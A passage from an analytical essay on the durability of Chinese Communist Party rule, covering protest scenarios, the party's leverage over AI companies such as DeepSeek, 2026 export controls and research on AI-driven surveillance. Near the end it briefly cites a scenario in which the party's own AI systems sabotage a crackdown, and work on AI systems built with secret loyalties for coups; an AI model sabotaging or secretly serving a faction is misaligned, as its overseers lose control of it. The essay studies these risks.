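| Contained protests | Some protesters win local concessions, and police jail organisers | Neither | China, 2025 |
| Policy retreat | Protests spread, and Beijing slows automation or pays compensation | Neither | China, 2022 |
| Split at the top | Leaders disagree in public about how to respond | Unity, until one side wins | China, 1989 |
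| Refusal to repress | Security forces let crowds take over city centres | Durability, and perhaps unity | East Germany, 1989 |

China already has contained protests, and a scenario can leave them in the background. Policy retreat deserves more attention because it can change how fast China adopts AI without changing who rules. Retreating would also be harder than it was in 2022, when the government could lift lockdowns in a day. It could not so quickly restore jobs that companies had learned to do without, and it would be reluctant to stop automating while the United States continued.

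A breakdown through unrest is much less likely. Popular revolts accounted for about 11 percent of the unconstitutional exits of dictators that Milan Svolik counted, and for 24 percent of exits among the very long-serving leaders whom Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied. Applying those shares to an annual hazard of regime breakdown between 1.3 and 3 percent gives a risk of roughly 0.1 to 0.7 percent a year. The calculation is crude, since it applies figures about leaders to the fall of regimes, and AI could raise or lower the risk. It is still a better starting point than the revolution around 2030 in *AI 2027*, which depends on two superintelligences arranging it.

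The branch should move quickly once it starts, because a story that advances a year at a time could skip the whole episode. In 2022 the government gave way within two weeks of the fire, and in 1989 seven weeks passed between Hu Yaobang's death and the shooting.

Total protest counts are a poor warning sign while censorship is changing. The same demand appearing in several provinces within a few days would be more informative, particularly if protesters named a national policy or leader. Unpaid wages among police officers, who would have to contain the protests, would also be a better sign, as would contradictory accounts of the same protest from senior leaders. Gaps in official data are harder to interpret. In August 2023 the statistics bureau stopped publishing the youth unemployment rate, which had reached 21.3 percent. It released a new measure five months later and no unrest followed,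 though the suspension had looked like panic.

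## The party's hold over AI companies

Private companies build most of China's leading AI models, so the unity assumption depends partly on whether the party can make them obey. It has many ways to do so, and it used several in a public fight with the country's most famous businessman in 2020. The party won, but the fight did enough harm that it later retreated.

### The instruments

The party's constitution requires any enterprise with three or more full party members to set up a party organisation. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In a private company, its formal role is weaker. It promotes party policy, checks that the firm obeys the law and guides the trade union. It cannot formally overrule the owner, but it gives officials a source of information inside the firm.

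A golden share is a small stake, typically 1 percent of a subsidiary, that gives a state fund outsized rights, such as a board seat and a veto over some decisions. In April 2021 a state-backed entity bought 1 percent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and appointed one of its three directors. State funds have mostly bought into subsidiaries that run news and video services, so the stakes were probably meant to control content rather than research.

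Before offering a generative AI model to the Chinese public, a company must pass a security assessment and file the model with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Companies filed 238 services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023, according to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. The requirement doesn't cover research, so it gives the regulator far more control over what companies sell than over what they train.

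Companies often comply before they have to. The regulator's rules on chatbots that imitate human companions took effect on 15 July 2026. ByteDance and Alibaba announced beforehand that they would switch off the custom agents in their apps, and Tencent had already removed a similar feature in June, according to China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026).

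**Money and computing power.** State funds buy shares in AI companies, state banks lend to them, and local governments subsidise their data centres. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the new five-year plan, the analyst Paul Triolo reports that some major banks aim to increase loans to innovative firms by about 30 percent. Planners also want government agencies to buy and lease computing power. Officials can threaten to withdraw this support, but that gives them little leverage over a company that can raise money elsewhere.

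Singer and Sheehan cite reports that some employees of DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in early 2025, handed in their passports because they had access to possible state secrets. Officials also told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States.

The start-up Manus developed its AI agent in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December the American company Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks, and in April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks banned the purchase. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a Chinese magazine article, reports that Manus announced in August that the deal was over. Moving to Singapore did not put Manus beyond Beijing's reach, presumably because its founders and early investors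 still had a lot to lose in China.

### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Companies may not export technologies on the catalogue's prohibited list, and they need a licence to export those on its restricted list. They can export any other technology after registering the contract, as the commerce ministry explained in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*.

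The proposed AI bans cover models trained on the most sensitive national data, and high-performance agents built for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. According to 荣, the core technology of a large model would need a licence if the model met any one of three conditions:

- training it took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training
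- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

The last test depends on how a model compares with its rivals, so a model could drop off the restricted list just because others overtook it. Separate tests cover agents, chip designs and computing clusters with 10,000 or more AI chips.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The controls would still have little effect on most of these models, because the ministries exempted technology that is already public, and anyone can download the DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba models. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so the exemption would not cover it.

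Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces. The controls would mainly affect sales of the underlying technology, foreign takeovers, and installing unreleased models on computers abroad. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the party-run Global Times, presents the proposal as routine and quotes the commerce ministry's assurance that it targets no particular country.

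The exemption covers models that are already public but may not cover the first release of a new one. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions simplified licences for open-source exports. If a company needs such a licence before it publishes a powerful new model, Beijing will have gained a say over open releases. Companies have had to register certain transfers since the day of the announcement. Public consultation closed on 15 November.

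Officials had been discussing limits since June with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (a Beijing AI company also known as Z.AI), according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The October draft is much closer to the mild end, as one would expect if the companies had some influence, though officials may have preferred mild rules anyway.

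### What defying the state cost Ant Group

Jack Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba, also controlled Ant Group, which ran the payment app Alipay and arranged loans for hundreds of millions of people. In October 2020 Ant was about to sell more than $34 billion of shares at a valuation of about $313 billion, in what would have been the largest share offering in history. On 24 October, Ma told an audience of bankers and officials in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a "pawnshop" mentality and that regulators were stifling innovation. Regulators summoned him on 2 November. The Shanghai exchange suspended the sale the next day, two days before trading was due to begin. Ma then disappeared from public view for almost three months.

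The speech was not the only reason. Ant arranged about 2.1 trillion yuan of loans but kept only about 2 percent of them on its own books, leaving banks with nearly all the risk. On the day regulators summoned Ma, they issued draft rules that would have required online lenders to fund at least 30 percent of any loan they made jointly with a bank. Ant could have needed around 600 billion yuan to comply. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that investigators had found well-connected people among Ant's investors, some with ties to political families that might challenge Xi Jinping. The case involved a real financial risk, a public insult and perhaps elite rivalry, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

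The campaign soon spread beyond Ant. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for abusing its market power. In July the internet regulator began investigating the ride-hailing company Didi, days after it listed in New York. The same month the government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, wiping out most of a large industry.

The fines were a tiny part of the cost. Alibaba's New York shares fell by about 80 percent between late October 2020 and late October 2022, a loss of more than $600 billion, while the Nasdaq index ended the period about where it had started. In July 2023 Ant offered to buy back some of its shares at a price that valued the company at about $79 billion, 75 percent less than before the cancelled sale. Covid lockdowns, stronger competitors and the threat of expulsion from American stock exchanges also hurt Chinese technology shares,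 so the campaign caused only part of these losses. Ke Rong, Daniel Sokol and colleagues compared sectors to isolate the effect of one measure, the February 2021 antitrust guidelines for online platforms, and found that it reduced venture investment in the sectors it covered.

The party got what it wanted from Ma. He gave up control of Ant in January 2023, when his share of the votes fell from more than 50 percent to about 6 percent. Neither he nor any other leading founder organised resistance. But by then the government needed private investment again. China's economy had slowed sharply, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had shown that its AI companies were behind. Regulators fined Ant about $1 billion in July 2023 and said they had dealt with most of the problems. In February 2025 Xi invited Ma to a televised meeting with business leaders, alongside DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng.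 A week later Alibaba announced it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years.

The case is strong evidence that a founder who defies the party will lose, but weaker evidence that the party would treat an AI company the same way today. In 2020 Chinese leaders believed they could tolerate the damage, and punishing a lender did not put China behind in a race they cared about.

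### Five companies and their interests

| Company | Who owns or funds it | Main conflict with the party's aims |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Its founder, with Tencent, the battery maker CATL and state investors since 2026 | Needs American chips |
| Alibaba | Public shareholders, many of them foreign | Sells cloud services and AI abroad |
| ByteDance | By its own account, about 60 percent global investors, the rest founders and staff | Earns much of its money abroad |
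| Moonshot | Venture investors, Alibaba and Tencent | Needs private capital, and gives its models away |
| Huawei | Its employees, through a trade union body | Few: it sells the chips that Beijing wants others to buy |

DeepSeek's ownership is changing fastest. It took no outside money until June 2026, when it raised about 50 billion yuan at a valuation of 400 billion. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion yuan of his own, which should keep him in charge, according to Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. Many people had expected the state's main chip fund to lead the round instead.

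DeepSeek's second funding round raised 105.5 billion yuan in October. State investors supplied 27 percent of the money, up from 2 percent in the first round, according to the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi, which cited The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. The state investors include China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life. Company records from November also list the two telecoms firms as investors, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*.

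That 27 percent, about 28.5 billion yuan, is a share of the money raised, not of the company. If DeepSeek was worth at least as much before the second round as after the first, the round valued it at 505.5 billion yuan or more, so the state investors bought at most about 5.6 percent of it. That is too little to outvote Liang, but DeepSeek may find it harder to refuse an official request after taking money from two state telecoms firms and a state insurer.

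AI companies and the government disagree most clearly over foreign chips. Developers want the best chips they can get, usually Nvidia's, while Beijing wants China to stop depending on foreign chips. Huawei is a national champion, a company that the state favours and relies on to lead a strategic industry, and it gains whenever officials discourage its customers from buying Nvidia's products. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that officials had urged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips, but that the company went back to Nvidia's after repeated technical failures.

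According to Arcesati's *China's next five-year bet on AI*, the government has since settled on a compromise that lets companies use foreign chips for the most demanding work while Huawei and others catch up. The Information reported that DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target partway through the second round, partly because high-end Nvidia chips kept getting more expensive. State investors may therefore be helping to buy the foreign chips that the government wants to replace with domestic ones.

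Companies and officials have so far mostly agreed on releasing models openly. Free models help Chinese companies attract users abroad, and they let provinces build local applications without training their own models. Companies and officials could disagree if a model became so capable that officials thought publishing it would help foreign armies or hackers. A company might also want to close its models to earn more from them, and Martin Chorzempa points out in DigiChina's forum that the five-year plan leaves Alibaba and others free to do so.

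### Rival ministries and provinces

These companies deal with several state bodies that have different aims. Singer and Sheehan describe how the lead on AI policy has moved between them. The science ministry was in charge after 2017 and promoted research. The Cyberspace Administration took over during the crackdown and focused mainly on information. From 2023 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, gained influence by arguing for growth. It signed that year's generative AI rules second, after the Cyberspace Administration, and in China the order of signatures indicates rank. The commerce ministry led the 2026 talks on export controls.

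Companies can sometimes use these differences. The Cyberspace Administration's first draft of the 2023 rules would have required developers to guarantee that training data and answers were true and accurate, which no developer could do. Scholars criticised the draft in public, Baidu and others lobbied quietly, and the final version was much softer. This is the best-documented case of AI companies changing a central policy. The companies persuaded officials who already worried about growth, rather than refusing to obey.

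Provinces and cities compete for AI companies with subsidies, research parks and targets. Liaoning's target is an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. Officials in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, have reportedly screened investors before they could meet the company's leaders and told headhunters not to approach its staff. They may have wanted to protect national secrets for Beijing, to keep a company that pays local taxes, or both.

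This competition wastes computing power. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in DigiChina's forum that local governments rushed to build data centres to meet targets, often without checking demand. State companies and agencies also prefer to run their own machines. Only about 28 percent of Chinese organisations' computing is in the cloud by one official think tank's measure, compared with roughly 60 percent in America. As a result, many small data centres compete for scarce AI chips. The new five-year plan is meant to give the central government more control over where data centres go, and to link them in a national network. Until the plan works, Beijing will find it easier to order companies to share chips than to gather them in one place.

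### Why control tightens and loosens

Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai argue that China has moved from state capitalism to what they call party-state capitalism. Under state capitalism, a government owns or steers companies mainly to make the economy grow, whereas under party-state capitalism the party puts its own security first. It places party cells in private firms, buys stakes in them and expects their political loyalty, which blurs the line between public and private business. Foreign governments then treat private Chinese companies as arms of the state and restrict them, which makes Beijing feel less secure and tighten its control further.

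This account fits the Manus case and the export controls well. It explains less well why the party loosened its control between 2022 and 2025, even though American chip restrictions had made the outside world more threatening.

In her 2024 book *High Wire*, the legal scholar Angela Zhang offers an explanation for the swings. While leaders want an industry to grow, regulators leave it alone because they could be blamed for slowing it down. Problems build up, and leaders are slow to hear about them. Eventually a scandal or crisis makes the leaders demand action. Agencies then switch from competing to be lenient to competing to be strict, and together they go further than anyone planned. Investors panic, growth suffers, and the leaders tell the agencies to ease off.

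Zhang's account fits the campaign of 2020 to 2022 better than the other two accounts do, but it only partly fits the export controls. The Manus sale was the kind of event that triggers action in her model, but the ministries then spent months consulting companies and produced a fairly narrow draft. They may have learned from the last crackdown.

Singer and Sheehan divide AI policy since 2017 into four periods. They argue that Beijing loosens control when it feels technologically weak or the economy struggles, and tightens control when technology and the economy are both strong.

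| Period | Economic growth | Confidence in Chinese AI | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | About 6.5% a year | Low | Loose |
| Early 2020 to late 2022 | 2.3% in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | High | Tight |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | 3.1% in 2022, 5.4% in 2023 | Low | Looser |
| Since early 2025 | Weak by past standards | High | Tightening |

Technological confidence alone fits all four periods in the table, but economic growth does not. Control was loose in the first period despite fast growth, and it has tightened since 2025 although the economy is weaker than in either of the first two periods. Four periods is a very small sample, and Singer and Sheehan drew the boundaries knowing what had happened. But if the pattern is real, a Chinese breakthrough in AI would bring more state control, and a widening American lead would bring less. *AI 2027* depicts the opposite, with China nationalising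 its AI research because it is falling behind.

### Three branches

In one branch, Beijing merges the leading laboratories into a state project or puts them under one command. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent gains the use of nearly all of China's AI chips within little more than a year, but at the end of 2026 the real companies were still raising money separately and competing for customers.

Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* makes the best case for this branch. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The article traces the term from a research goal in the 2017 national plan, through a state-backed institute in Beijing and several provincial programmes, to the national AI plan of August 2025. It concludes that the party already mobilises state bodies, laboratories and companies together. However,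 its evidence is mostly policy documents, which show what officials want more reliably than they show what companies do.

Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, reads the same strategy differently in DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's April 2025 meeting with the Politburo about AI. She argues that Beijing gives strong support but leaves breakthroughs to the market, and that it has chosen to spread AI through the economy instead of putting key resources behind a few handpicked AGI champions. The 2026 five-year plan supports her view. Ben Murphy of Georgetown University notes in the later DigiChina forum that the plan promises leading companies more freedom to choose their methods and partners, even on state-funded projects.

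Ownership is another obstacle. Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong in early 2027, and Alibaba and ByteDance have many foreign shareholders. Beijing could override shareholders, but their losses would probably frighten investors at least as much as the Ant affair did. A scenario in which Beijing does so therefore needs a strong trigger, such as a war over Taiwan, a complete loss of foreign chips, or proof that the United States was close to superintelligence.

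Under **continued bargaining**, companies stay separate, obey clear orders, and negotiate over everything else. Most of the recent evidence favours this branch. The ministries consulted companies before proposing export controls and left the companies' main foreign business alone. DeepSeek took state money while its founder kept control. Huawei gets support, but its rivals may still use Nvidia chips. Continued bargaining is the best default for a scenario that ends in the next two or three years. Under it, a Chinese promise about AI would take longer to carry out than one by a single state laboratory, because officials would have to settle the details with half a dozen companies.

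**Companies or founders gain independent power.** In this branch, a company refuses something the leadership badly wants and gets away with it. There is almost no evidence that this has happened. Ma lost control of Ant, Manus lost its buyer, and Baidu won in 2023 only because part of the government agreed with it. Chinese courts don't protect companies from the party, and the companies' staff, data centres and founders are mostly within its reach.

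AI could still change the balance, because the party can credibly threaten to punish a company only if it can do without that company. It could do without Ant, whose customers could use other lenders and payment apps. But if only one Chinese laboratory could keep up with America, closing it or arresting its founder might make China lose the race, and both sides would know it. Several Chinese companies now make competitive models, so Beijing can replace any one of them. Merging them into a single national laboratory would remove that safeguard. The laboratory's head would depend completely on the state for money and chips, but the state would depend just as much on him, so the first branch could lead to the third.

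| Branch | Unity assumption | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Merger | Holds on paper, though one laboratory becomes very hard to replace | Companies transfer chips or researchers to a shared project, or Beijing cancels stock listings |
| Bargaining | Holds on major questions, with delays | Officials soften draft rules, and state investors stay in the minority |
| Independent weight | Fails on AI policy | A founder criticises a central policy and keeps his job, or a company ignores an order without punishment |

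The treatment of DeepSeek will be especially informative. Another large funding round led by state investors, or a state official on its board with a veto over research, would point towards a merger. Bargaining will continue much as before if the final export rules let companies publish their best models after a quick formality. But if officials begin refusing permission, the companies will lose the freedom that helped them win users around the world.

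## Whether AI itself strengthens party rule

The annual hazard of 1.3 to 3 percent is based mostly on the survival rates of regimes that had informers and card files but no advanced AI. That range is too high for the coming years if AI makes the party harder to overthrow, and may be too low if AI creates new dangers for it. Direct evidence is scarce. *How Authoritarianism Transforms* cites only a handful of studies of how technology affects protest or the lifespan of regimes, and calls for more. The best research on China measures narrower outcomes, such as local protests, political arrests and county government spending.

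### Facial recognition and local unrest

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial recognition helps Chinese police prevent unrest, and whether police orders help the companies that make the technology. They collected nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition firms. They measured unrest using GDELT, a database that automatically extracts events from news reports. It recorded 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020.

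When a prefecture (an area usually centred on one city) had about 18 more incidents of unrest than usual in a quarter, its security agencies signed roughly 0.7 more facial-recognition contracts in the next quarter. They also bought more cameras.

It is harder to show that the purchases work. Police buy most where they expect unrest, so a simple comparison could make the technology look useless. The researchers got around this with the weather, which affects whether people gather and which no police bureau controls. Weather alone predicted little. They therefore combined 18 weather measures with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day, and used a statistical procedure to pick the combinations that best predicted local unrest. Then they checked whether the same favourable weather led to less unrest where police already had more facial recognition. In simplified form:

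unrest = *a* × weather + *b* × (weather × AI) + other factors

"Weather" is how much conditions favoured unrest, and "AI" is how much facial recognition the police had bought by the previous quarter. Both are in standard deviations from the average. The estimates were 0.92 for *a* and −0.23 for *b*. A one-standard-deviation increase in how much the weather favoured unrest therefore raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations where police had an average amount of AI, and by 0.69, a quarter less, where they had one standard deviation more.

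Buying AI and cameras together cut the effect by more than half, while cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by hospitals, schools and state banks made no significant difference either, so the result probably isn't just due to some cities being richer or better run. But the estimate is imprecise. With the most controls, a rough 95 percent range for the reduction is 2 to 54 percent.

The companies gained too. In the two years after its first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. These firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting, and Beraja and colleagues found no sign that their competitors suffered. So repression does not necessarily slow Chinese innovation, at least in facial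 recognition. The result may not extend to companies like DeepSeek, because police photographs and video are much less useful for training a language model.

Beraja and colleagues caution that AI is not yet the main source of China's political stability. Their data cover ordinary local unrest, which the party had survived for decades without facial recognition. A nationwide grievance is a harder test of the technology. In November 2022, protests spread to more than 20 cities even though China's cities were full of cameras. The technology mattered more afterwards. Police traced protesters who had covered their faces and went to their homes to warn them, according to Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) in *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute.

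### More arrests, fewer hospital beds

Better surveillance also changes how local governments treat people who have not protested. Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that a dictator who cannot tell determined opponents from people who are only mildly unhappy has to keep everyone content with clinics, welfare and farm support. Once he can identify the few who would organise a protest, arresting them is cheaper than providing these benefits to everyone.

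Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a police programme that linked population databases, identity checks at hotels and stations, and internet monitoring. Its second phase added street cameras. Counties completed the systems at different times, so he could compare changes in counties with and without them.

After the first phase, security spending rose by 4 to 12 percent more in counties with completed systems. Counties that piloted the cameras detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year, a large increase on an average of 0.13. They fell about 2 percent behind other counties in hospital beds and about 5 percent behind in grain output. There was no clear effect on school enrolment. The evidence on public goods is weaker than the evidence on arrests, because grain output is an indirect measure of government spending and the pilot counties may have been urbanising faster for other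 reasons.

The difference in arrests had disappeared by 2017. Xu suggests that police had already arrested most dissidents, or that dissidents had learned to hide. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that surveillance also makes ordinary people follow rules more carefully at first, but that this effect fades as they get used to being watched and reassess the risk of disobeying.

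Digital surveillance may also provoke less resentment than surveillance by people. In a talk listed in Rutgers University's *China Calendar* (2022), Xu reported that both kinds deter people from taking part in politics. He concluded that digital surveillance could expand quickly without much resistance because it intrudes less on daily life.

If Xu is right about public goods, surveillance could reduce protest in most years while raising the risk of unrest later. A county that neglects its clinics because it can arrest protest organisers will have more unhappy residents and depend more on catching every organiser in time.

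### Language models in police stations and courts

Since early 2025, many Chinese police bureaus have announced that they use DeepSeek's models. Ryan and colleagues cite one in Gansu province whose system analyses suspects' movements and vehicles using video and sensor data. Some uses are mundane. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek* describes a Nanchang police station that used the model to look up the law for a family's housing dispute, though it also reports that Chengdu's police connected DeepSeek to their data centres.

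Other projects try to predict unrest. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) reviews patent filings from the past two years. A police academy in Fujian proposed combining cameras, sound sensors and official reports to detect a crowd that might become a protest. A law university in Chongqing designed a system to assess petitioners, people who take complaints about officials to higher authorities. It would rate them as high risk if they had no steady job for a year, stayed at home for a week, or posted inflammatory comments more than three times in a month.

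Leaked files from Geedge Networks, which sells a commercial version of China's internet censorship system, show similar ambitions. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) found evidence of a design that combines people's internet traffic with their locations. Benson told the *New York Times* that Geedge's researchers were trying to predict what citizens would do next and with whom (quoted in NDTV's *Geedge Networks develops AI tech to predict potential government dissenters in China*).

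In Shanghai, AI already limits prosecutors' discretion. They can still decide not to charge a suspect when the model recommends charges, or prefer probation when it recommends prison, but they have to explain why and submit a form for approval, which leaves a record.

AI also does much of the censoring online, deleting banned material within seconds. But Ryan and colleagues found from more than 100 job advertisements that companies still hire people to catch satire, coded language and posts in Uyghur or Tibetan.

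Most of this evidence shows what institutions want to do, because a patent or a press release does not prove that a system works. No study comparable to *AI-tocracy* has measured whether language models reduce protest. Freedom House's count of dissent still rose sharply in 2025, the year of the DeepSeek announcements, so any immediate effect was too small to reverse the trend.

### Rule without human enforcers

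All of these systems help human officials do their jobs. Anthropic argues that more powerful AI could replace those officials, and that this would remove an old limit on authoritarian rule.

A leader who wants to crush an uprising needs thousands of people to identify protesters, arrest them and perhaps shoot them. Any of these people may refuse, as General Xu Qinxian did in 1989, and a leader who expects refusals may not dare to give the order. Soldiers may have relatives in the crowd, and they have to guess which side will win. Like other citizens, they have what Timur Kuran calls thresholds, the levels of opposition at which they would join in, so each refusal makes the next one more likely. Obedient machines would keep following orders however many people refused.

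The leader would also need his generals and police chiefs less, so they could demand a smaller share of power.

Some researchers go further and argue that AI could make a regime permanent. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the general case in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), which is not specifically about China. Human rulers die, and their successors change course. A sufficiently advanced AI could keep exact copies of its instructions, compare the copies to catch errors, and go on enforcing the instructions long after the people who wrote them had died. That would remove both revolt and succession as sources of change.

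Permanence is a much stronger claim than durability. A regime with only a 0.1 percent chance of falling each year would still have an even chance of falling within about 700 years. Its chance of falling within 14 years would be 1.4 percent, so whether it would last for centuries or for ever makes little difference to a scenario that ends in 2040.

Both arguments assume that the machines will obey, and a government may be unable to check whether they will. In *AI 2027* the party's own AI systems sabotage its crackdown. The argument about enforcers also describes machines that Chinese police do not appear to have yet. Ryan and colleagues report that police in the city of Jiujiang had deployed more than 560 drones by 2024, but used them for patrols and reconnaissance. The nearest evidence of machines replacing police comes from Beraja and colleagues, who found that police departments hired fewer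 officers in the year after they bought facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits had desk jobs.

### The people behind the cameras

Minxin Pei, who had earlier predicted the party's slow decay, argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that Chinese surveillance depends more on people and organisation than on devices. Police, neighbourhood committees, employers and universities all watch people for the party, helped by a very large number of part-time informants. Most of this network predates facial recognition. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, likewise describes a merger of digital technology with grassroots organisations.

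The newest proposals still rely on that network. Many of the systems that China Media Project describes would use reports from "grid workers", community staff who each monitor an assigned group of homes and upload what they see through an app. If a grid worker invents reports to meet a target, the AI will analyse false information.

Prediction could even create more work for people. Suppose that 100,000 of China's 1.4 billion people would organise a protest, and that an AI system classifies everyone with 99 percent accuracy. It would flag 99,000 of the organisers, but also about 14 million people with no such plans. Fewer than one in 140 of those flagged would be a real organiser, and someone would have to separate them from the rest. The party might accept the errors. In Xinjiang, surveillance software wrongly marked some people as high risk, and police had orders to follow it anyway. Doing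 the same nationwide would give millions of people a new grievance.

Pei's argument is strong against the claim that machines have already replaced the party's watchers. It is weaker as a forecast, because language models are good at reading and sorting reports. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, police in the city of Kunshan used AI in one fraud case to trace 87 linked accounts and help arrest nine suspects within three days. The work would normally have taken five or six officers two weeks. This is the police's own account, and fraud leaves a clearer trail than dissent, but the saving in labour is plausible.

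Visiting a petitioner at home or holding back a crowd is much harder to automate, and these are also the jobs where officers refusing orders would hurt the party most. AI is therefore likely to save a lot of police labour well before the party can stop depending on the loyalty of its police and soldiers.

### What rulers cannot find out

Preference falsification hides opposition from rulers as well as from outsiders. Martin Dimitrov, in his 2023 book *Dictatorship and Information*, distinguishes information that a regime collects by watching people from information that people volunteer, chiefly through complaints. Complaints are valuable because people complain only if they expect the government to respond. In communist Bulgaria, complaints fell in the late 1980s even though people were not content, and the regime collapsed shortly afterwards.

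AI lets the party learn much more through surveillance, but it could lead people to volunteer less information. If petitioning officials gave someone a risk score, as in the Chongqing proposal, sensible people would petition less. Noema's *China's 'responsive' authoritarianism* identifies the same tension between tighter control and the government's wish for public feedback.

Censorship adds another distortion. Under national standards, developers are supposed to exclude any source of training data in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal or undesirable". Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts showed in 2021 how censorship can carry over into AI. They trained simple language models on Baidu's online encyclopedia, which is censored, and on the Chinese-language Wikipedia. "Democracy" was more closely associated with negative words in the Baidu model than in the Wikipedia model.

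Recent models have the same problem. When researchers showed an Alibaba model a photograph of a protest against abuses in Xinjiang, it described people holding signs with "incorrect statements", according to Global Issues' *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026). Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* reports that leading Chinese models also give distorted answers about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and that the controls can remain after another developer retrains a model for local use.

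This matters for government because officials are starting to use the models. Official guidelines from October 2025, available in English in CSET's *China Government AI Model Use Guidelines*, call for wider use of large models to assist government staff. An official who asks a censored model why a town is protesting may get the party's own explanation.

The gap is limited because the police can build systems on private messages, payments and phone locations, which reveal more than public opinion polls do. Technology can also get around officials who lie. In a 2022 study, Michael Greenstone, Guojun He and colleagues found that reported levels of one major pollutant rose by about 35 percent when Beijing replaced locally run air-pollution monitors with automatic ones. Local officials had been hiding the pollution, and the new monitors made this much harder.

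AI will probably help Xi Jinping most with facts that sensors can record, such as pollution, traffic or electricity use. It will be less help in judging whether a general is loyal or whether a regiment would fire on a crowd. Such loyalty is rarely tested, so there are few past cases to learn from, and officers and soldiers have a strong reason to behave loyally until they are tested.

### A weapon for insiders

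AI that can do the work of soldiers, officials and hackers could protect the party from the public, but it could also endanger the party from within. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that such AI would remove that need. It identifies three dangers: AI systems that openly obey one leader instead of the law, systems deliberately built with secret loyalties, and a small group's exclusive access to the most powerful models.

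The argument is consistent with the earlier calculation about plots. If each plotter has a 90 percent chance of keeping the secret, a plot that needs ten people has about a 35 percent chance of staying secret (0.9^10), while one that needs two people and a capable AI system has an 81 percent chance. Purges and informers work by making plotters afraid of one another, and that fear matters less when there are only two of them.

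In China, a threat to the leadership could come from whoever controls the AI of the police, the army or a leading laboratory. Pei describes how the party has long divided surveillance among several organisations so that no secret-police chief can use it against the leadership. Systems that pool everyone's data in one place could undo that protection.

Xi has more to gain from AI than any other party insider. An AI system that watched his colleagues and reported only to him would make him even harder to remove. That would strengthen him but weaken the party, whose interests may differ from his. It would also make the succession more dangerous, because rivals would fight over who inherited the system.

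Xu expects the opposite, arguing that surveillance makes a military coup less likely because a dictator who can stop protests early relies less on the army. Both arguments may be right, since power would shift from generals to whoever ran the surveillance system. Neither has been tested by events, because no AI-enabled coup is known to have happened in China or anywhere else.

### Effects along the ladder of political change

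AI would affect the rungs of the ladder differently.

| Rung | Likely effect of AI | Main reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy reversal | Rarer, but perhaps later and more abrupt | Police contain more protests, and leaders hear less criticism | Some, from local unrest |
| Leader exit | None on death, though removal becomes harder | The leader can watch his colleagues | Argument only |
| Contested succession | Possibly more dangerous | Rivals compete for control of the systems | Argument only |
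| Loss of central control | Less likely | Beijing can check local facts directly | Some, from pollution monitors |
| Regime breakdown | Less likely through revolt, uncertain through insiders | Fewer protests spread, but plots need fewer people | Mixed |
| Democratisation | Less likely | A new autocrat would inherit the surveillance system | Argument only |

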